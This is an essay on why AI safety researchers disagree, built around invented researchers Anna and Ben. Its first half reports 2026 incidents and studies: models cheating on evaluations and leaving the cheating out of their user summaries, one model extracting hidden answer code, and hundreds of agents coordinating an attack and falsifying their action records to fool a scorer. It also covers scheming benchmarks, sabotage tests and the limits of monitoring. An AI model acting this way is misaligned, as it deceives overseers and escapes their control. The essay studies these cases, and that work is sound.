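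An agent that can reliably score its ideas doesn't need to know in advance which are good, because it can try a hundred and keep the best. Without a score, it has to judge them itself, and its mistakes remain unless somebody notices them. There is not yet a test for whether a plan would align a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

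*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives four reasons why undetected errors are likely to be a bigger problem in AI research than in human research. Training discourages the mistakes reviewers catch, so those that remain are the ones reviewers miss. AI mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know how to find. Some of the AI's arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate. And AI systems with the same weights or training data tend to make the same mistakes, so having one check another may achieve little. For example, if three reviewers each miss a fifth of all errors independently, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, as many as 20% could.

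An investigation in August had trouble with poor work by an AI system. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of its errors went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read so much in the time available.

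Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators considered whether it might be misleading them. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have. This was real safety research that relied on AI, and poor work definitely harmed it, while deception was only a possibility. That favours Ben's view of today's models. But a summary that is too favourable to a misbehaving AI could come from carelessness or deceit, and the investigators had no good way to tell which.

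### Cheating and hiding it

Headlines about deceptive AI usually describe a model *cheating*, which means breaking the rules of its task to get a good result, or *deceiving an overseer*, which means hiding or misreporting what it did. Neither is scheming unless the model is also trying to gain power later. A student who copies an answer and denies it may only want to pass the exam.

In June, METR (2026) could not reliably measure Sol's *time horizon* because Sol cheated. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

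| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

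Even when a task is scored automatically, an AI agent can skip work without the score showing it. But cheating need not ruin a study if researchers look for it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating.

Newer tests show that models differ widely in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In December, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported that in a test by the security company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash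 62.8%. Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time on this test, so the rates depend on the test as well as the model. Still, the differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce visible cheating.

Many models also hide their cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Forkast reports that the institute also found that Sol often left its cheating out of its summaries for users, although it had called it cheating in its private reasoning. These models were deceiving their overseers, which should worry Anna. But Sol described its cheating openly in its reasoning, which suggests that it wasn't making much effort to hide its intentions from anyone who could read that reasoning.

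### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The attack on Hugging Face looks more like scheming than any other incident in 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and around 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would mark their test. Many had tasks that couldn't be completed by the permitted method. They had found a forbidden way to get the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them.

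The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents. It also judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

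At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

Anna should therefore treat the attack as weak evidence of scheming, because the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. It is stronger evidence of what scheming AIs could do, because hundreds of agents cooperated, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Wentworth had thought that AIs might fail to cooperate in this way. The agents may have cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to work together in certain situations, but the investigators did not examine this.

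The attack also shows a possibility besides slop and scheming. An AI that wants only a good score may do alignment research badly and then work hard to make it look good. The result would be as useless as slop, but better instructions or more ability might not fix it, because the AI would already know the work was bad. Monitoring of the kind Shlegeris studies could help catch such an AI even if it had no interest in power, so Ben has a reason to value some control research without sharing Anna's fear.

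### Tests for scheming

Experiments on power-seeking give very different results depending on how researchers set them up. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave leading models ordinary tasks in managing computer systems, and another AI judged that they sought power in 1.82% of tasks. The judge readily detected power-seeking when the experimenters told models to pursue it, so an inability to detect it probably doesn't explain the low figure.

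*SchemeArena* (2026) found much higher rates of scheming in agents based on older models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With no assigned long-term goal, no hints and no outside pressure, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of cases by the study's definition. When the researchers gave them an explicit long-term goal, such as making sure that people would keep using the agent, the rates rose to between 74% and 81%.

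An AI that pursues a goal somebody has given it may only be following instructions. The higher rates are therefore better evidence of what could happen if a developer or user assigned a dangerous goal than of whether training produces one. The rates without an assigned goal are more relevant to Anna, but the researchers suggest that the artificial environment caused the behaviour.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second-hand summary of METR's work, says that 25 of 44 incidents involved both deception and actions the AI had no permission to take, but that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking. If the summary is accurate, companies often see the first signs Anna would expect, but have no clear evidence of the aim that would make this behavior scheming.

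Apollo Research tests some new models for scheming and similar behaviour before companies release them (*Scheming research*). In July it found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it compared Sol with. This is only mildly reassuring, because the finding doesn't establish how great the risk from those models was. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried a training method that greatly reduced covert misbehaviour without eliminating it. But the models were increasingly able to recognise tests, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they knew they were being tested. OpenAI added that the results depended on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning.

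The form of scheming that matters most to Anna and Ben's disagreement is sabotage of safety research. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations in which a model helps with safety research inside an AI company. Similar tests on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 gave some initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. However, such tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

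### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

METR took some reassurance from Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would also detect something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

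This makes GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% hard to interpret. It could result from better training, or from the model having learned which behaviour testers look for. Apollo raised the same doubt in July about the general decline in visible misbehaviour. It reported that training products with reinforcement learning, as companies do, makes models more inclined to seek whatever they think will earn reward. An OpenAI or Anthropic researcher quoted in Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) expects future models that are smarter than people to deceive them successfully.

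How much a clean result should change Anna's mind depends on how likely a scheming model would be to produce it. Let *p* be her estimate before the test that the model is scheming, *s* the chance that a scheming model would pass, and *h* the chance that an honest one would:

probability of scheming after a pass = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and that an honest model would pass a test 99% of the time. If a schemer would pass 90% of the time, a pass should lower her estimate only to 18.5%. If the test is so hard to recognise that a schemer would pass only 30% of the time, a pass should lower it to 7%. So Anna needn't ignore every clean result, but she should ask how well the testers disguised the test.

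Ben has a similar problem. If reviewers find no errors in a piece of AI research, he learns little unless they would probably have found any that existed.

### An experiment that could separate the two fears

To tell slop from scheming, researchers could compare an AI's mistakes on pairs of research projects that are equally difficult and equally hard to check. One project in each pair would help people control AI, and the other would be unrelated to control. Experts who already knew the answers would grade the results, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers would also vary whether the AI expected an expert to check its work.

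The table gives invented rates of serious error for an AI that does poor work, one that cheats for a good score, and one that schemes.

| Explanation | Control project, check expected | Control project, no check expected | Other project, check expected | Other project, no check expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slop | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Cheating | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Scheming | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

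If errors rose only in unchecked work on control, Ben should worry much more about scheming. If errors rose in all unchecked work, that would suggest the AI cared mostly about its score. If they stayed the same everywhere, Anna should worry somewhat less, though the AI might have recognised the experiment and behaved accordingly. Showing that the AI could do better after further training wouldn't establish that it had been holding back, because a sloppy AI might improve just as much.

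Two projects would be far too few. Researchers would need about 350 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 40%. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each project, so using the model could cost up to $2.1 million for the two unchecked groups alone, and the experts' time would probably cost more than that. If sabotage doubled the error rate from 30% to 60%, about 40 projects of each kind would be enough. Researchers could therefore look for blatant sabotage fairly soon, but an AI that spoiled only a few important results would be much harder to catch.

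## How far beliefs about risk explain researchers' verdicts

An experiment like that one could change how much Anna fears scheming. Her verdicts on alignment techniques would change too, because Anna is an invented researcher who calculates them from her beliefs about risk. Real researchers may reach their verdicts in other ways, and some may believe in a threat model because it justifies work they already wanted to do.

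Beliefs about risk explain researchers' verdicts only if researchers disagree about which risk pathways are likely and their verdicts follow from that disagreement. Surveys give good evidence that researchers disagree about the pathways, but almost none that their verdicts follow from it.

### How widely researchers disagree about pathways

In August 2020, 75 of 135 invited AI safety and governance researchers completed an online survey about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The organisers asked them to suppose that AI had caused one, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The options were a single hostile AI that quickly takes over the world, several AIs that learn to seek influence, AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

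The median answers for the named scenarios were nearly equal, at 10% to 12.5%, and the median for the others was 20%. But individuals disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less.

The middle half of the answers for the single hostile AI ran from 5% to 20%, a range wide enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from a hostile AI by a fifth and raises the risk from misuse by a fifth, and two researchers both give misuse 10%. A researcher who gives the hostile AI 5% should then conclude that the technique raises the total risk, while one who gives it 20% should conclude that the technique lowers it. How likely they think a catastrophe is doesn't affect this result, because the survey percentages are shares of the total risk.

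The respondents' median confidence in these numbers was 2, on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (answers as certain as the odds of a fair die). Beliefs that people hold with so little confidence may not guide their choice of research. The survey also predates ChatGPT, had no separate category for slop, and deliberately left out questions about what anyone should do.

Some researchers doubt that people think in complete scenarios. In one online discussion, a participant assumed that people often choose their research based on threat models, so that someone who fears AIs nobody can understand will do different work from someone who fears one AI with a subtly wrong goal. Another replied that most people have expectations about narrower questions, such as how explicitly an AI will represent its preferences. If so, a researcher's verdicts could depend on beliefs about AI that a list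 of catastrophes would leave out.

### Why people disagree about the total risk

Most surveys don't ask how AI would cause a catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in a large survey because it asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism.

The most thorough study of why people disagree also focused on total risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median worried participant began with a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and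 ended with 20%. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap.

Participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

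That figure is less discouraging than it sounds, because people who expected one answer to settle their dispute would already disagree less. Several answers together might resolve more of the dispute, but the institute didn't know how much they would overlap. The worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or an AI that visibly sought power.

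Much of the gap was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The definition of catastrophe also mattered, because it covered only extinction or an almost total collapse of civilisation and left out a takeover or dictatorship that most people survived. Ryan Greenblatt thought this focus could mislead, because he considered extremely bad outcomes perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

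Researchers can disagree enormously about total risk and still reach the same verdicts. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. The weighted sum from the first section gives a similar result. If one researcher's probabilities are all a twentieth of another's, every technique has a twentieth of the effect on risk, but no helpful technique becomes harmful. The two might still disagree about whether a technique is worth the money.

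Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Most of the experts were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some expected AI to remain a tool that people could switch off, while others expected it to become an agent that would try to preserve itself.

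In the survey, 17% of respondents agreed that safety research often slows important progress and wastes time, which is close to a verdict on that research. Respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to agree. The correlation was 0.30, so either belief accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.

Comparing professions suggests an even weaker connection. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks. On the claim that safety work wastes time, they averaged 2.14 and 2.29. The two groups differed greatly in their beliefs about risk but hardly at all in their attitudes to safety research. However, ten people are too few for a reliable average, and the statement about safety work combines two complaints, so someone who wants AI to slow down could agree with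 half of it.

Field suggests that many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments, since 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. But familiarity with that idea accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated, and being worried may lead people to read more about AI safety. Reading a short passage, such as one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, barely changed participants' views.

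### Surveys about both risk and research

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, comes closer to linking beliefs about risk with verdicts on research. In it, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Forty-three wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more.

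So a belief about timing was associated with a research priority, but the organisers didn't ask how likely an AI takeover was compared with a human one. The respondents' comments also show why probabilities alone may not predict priorities. One wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. Another had mainly favoured whatever seemed most neglected, so either could consider a pathway very dangerous and still vote to spend less on it.

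Critics of the survey pointed out that the people invited tended to share an outlook, and that several widely read memos for the meeting had argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The question was also ambiguous, since some people may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a larger one.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked about research in far more detail. Fifty-three experts rated areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability. An area was important if success would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow had the highest product of the two ratings, 21.25 out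 of 25, although only three experts had rated its importance. Because the survey combined all severe harms, the ratings don't show whether an expert who gave high marks to tests for dangerous knowledge feared misuse more than takeover.

No known study has asked researchers how likely they think each pathway is and compared their answers with their verdicts on particular techniques. The idea that threat models drive the verdicts therefore relies on what researchers say when they argue, and on guesses about what someone with a given fear ought to conclude. Someone guessing Critch's view of interpretability from his fears, for example, would have guessed wrong.

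### What co-authorship can and cannot show

The most visible division is between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, who study present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, reported that 83.1% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences were between people in the same field. They counted joint authorship, so their figures don't measure how often the two groups cite each other. They considered citations a noisier sign of contact between fields. Jha and colleagues mistakenly describe the paper as a study of citations.

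The 83.1% figure also makes the fields look more separate than they are. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had written papers that matched keywords for both subjects. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their own field. For every collaboration between the fields, that means 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

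(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly and does not include a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side.

Some separation between the two fields is still likely, but it could come from different values, university departments, funders or conferences as easily as from different threat models. Jha and colleagues believe that the two fields' aims conflict, but they agree that evidence of separate communities can't establish this.

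### Different predictions about the same technique

The disputes over interpretability were mostly between people who feared misaligned AI but expected the research to have different effects. If differing expectations about effects are the main cause of disagreement more generally, researchers who assign similar probabilities to the risk pathways should disagree about techniques almost as often as those who assign different ones. Their verdicts should also converge when an experiment settles what effect a technique has. Training models against a lie detector would be a good test. If the detector still worked afterwards and the critics still objected, they would have to be worried about something other than the training breaking the detector.

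Researchers can also agree about what a technique does but disagree about what would have happened without it. Christiano and his critic spent much of their argument on how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF. A survey could test how much this matters by describing a new technique to two randomly chosen groups. One would read that a large company will adopt it within a year anyway, and the other that nobody else is working on it. If opinions within each group were much closer than among people who had read neither statement, different guesses about the counterfactual would explain much of the disagreement.

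### Values and preferred methods

Differences in values probably explain more of the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers than of the disagreement within alignment research. Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from the ethics side that concern about speculative catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Someone could accept the safety researchers' estimates of how likely catastrophe is and still make this objection.

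An interviewer could isolate the role of values by using the rough test from the first section and asking two opponents to give their verdicts again, this time assuming the same probabilities, effects and counterfactual. The interviewer could also ask how much extra risk of extinction each would accept to avoid a permanent dictatorship. If their answers predicted their verdicts on corrigibility better than their fears of takeover and misuse did, the dispute would be mainly about how bad each outcome is.

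The effect of researchers' preferred methods is harder to separate from that of their threat models, because preferred methods can shape both their beliefs about risk and their verdicts on research. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems in the abstract. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar difference between its worried participants, who gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and sceptics, who wanted demonstrations. Distrust of long arguments may lead someone both to doubt that AIs will scheme and to prefer experiments to theory, in which case her threat model would match her verdicts without causing them.

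Researchers could be asked to choose between pairs of projects with the same stated effects on risk, one a mathematical proof and the other an experiment. If engineers kept choosing the experiment even when both projects addressed the danger they feared most, that would suggest that they prefer experiments as a method.

### Careers and reasoning backwards

People may also overrate research that pays their salary or brings them status. For their survey, O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. Career interest would produce this result, but so would people choosing to work on areas they already considered important.

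There are clear exceptions, such as Nanda, who thinks his own field, interpretability, is too popular. A better test would follow researchers who change jobs. If their verdicts changed soon after the move rather than in the months before it, the new employer would be a more likely cause than a change of mind that led them to leave. Anonymous answers would also help, because people who criticise their employer's methods only in private may be protecting their careers rather than deceiving themselves.

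A researcher who enjoys a certain kind of work may also reason backwards, gradually coming to believe in the threat model that makes it valuable, even if she would earn just as much doing something else. Christiano traced his support for RLHF to beliefs he held before he started working on it, but he gave this account years later. What researchers wrote before choosing a project is better evidence of their earlier beliefs than what they remember later.

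In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario since entering the field. It would be useful to know whether their research changed as well. If most carried on with the same projects and found new reasons for them, threat models would look more like justifications for research choices than causes of them.

An experiment could test this more directly. Some training programmes that place new researchers with mentors could randomly assign equally suitable applicants to work on AI control or on preventing coups. Both groups should get the same reading on both dangers, since otherwise their beliefs might differ simply because each had learned more about one. If the first group then came to fear scheming more and the second came to fear coups more, the work would have shaped their beliefs.

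The institute's study raises the related possibility that people adopt the beliefs of those around them. Both sides expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be because a change of mind by people they trust would signal new information than because participants want to fit in.

### A study that could test the explanation

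To test whether beliefs about risk explain the verdicts, researchers would need to collect the two separately. Suppose 100 alignment researchers each considered ten techniques. In one session, they would estimate the probability of each pathway, including an "other" category. In another, several weeks apart, they would estimate how much each technique would raise or lower the risk on each pathway, compared with a stated account of what would happen without it. They would also say how bad each outcome would be. In a third session, they would say whether each technique did good or harm.

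The organisers could then use the weighted sum to calculate the verdict each person's estimates implied. If these closely matched the stated verdicts, that would show that people's beliefs and verdicts were consistent, but not which beliefs were responsible. To find that out, the organisers could swap estimates between people who disagreed.

In an invented example, Dan puts the risk of an AI takeover at 20% and the risk from slop at 5%, while Eva puts them at 12% and 10%. Dan expects a technique to raise the takeover risk by 10% and cut the slop risk by 5%. Eva expects it to raise the takeover risk by 2% and cut the slop risk by 20%.

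| Change in total risk | With Dan's expected effects | With Eva's expected effects |
|---|---|---|
| With Dan's probabilities | +1.75 points | −0.6 points |
| With Eva's probabilities | +0.7 points | −1.76 points |

Dan opposes the technique and Eva supports it. They have different threat models, but their dispute is about the technique's effects, because Dan would still oppose it if he adopted Eva's probabilities but would support it if he adopted her view of the effects. If the organisers repeated this comparison for every pair who disagreed, they could report how many disputes would disappear if both people had the same probabilities, and how many if both expected the same effects.

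The estimates should also predict a person's verdicts better than simpler facts do, such as their employer and research field. Otherwise, threat models would add little to the explanation.

A study could test for backwards reasoning by having half of the participants give their verdicts in the first session and half in the last. If the calculated and stated verdicts matched 85% of the time when the verdicts came first, but only 70% when they came last, that would suggest that people had adjusted their estimates to fit a verdict they had already given. With 100 participants, the study could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points if each person's answers were only slightly alike. Several of the techniques should be new, because most alignment researchers already have an opinion about RLHF or interpretability and may long ago have settled on beliefs that support that opinion.

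Respondents to the 2020 survey were so unsure that some mismatches would mean very little. The organisers should therefore ask for every estimate twice. If a person's second set of estimates reversed a fifth of the calculated verdicts, uncertainty alone could explain a similar number of mismatches with the stated verdicts.
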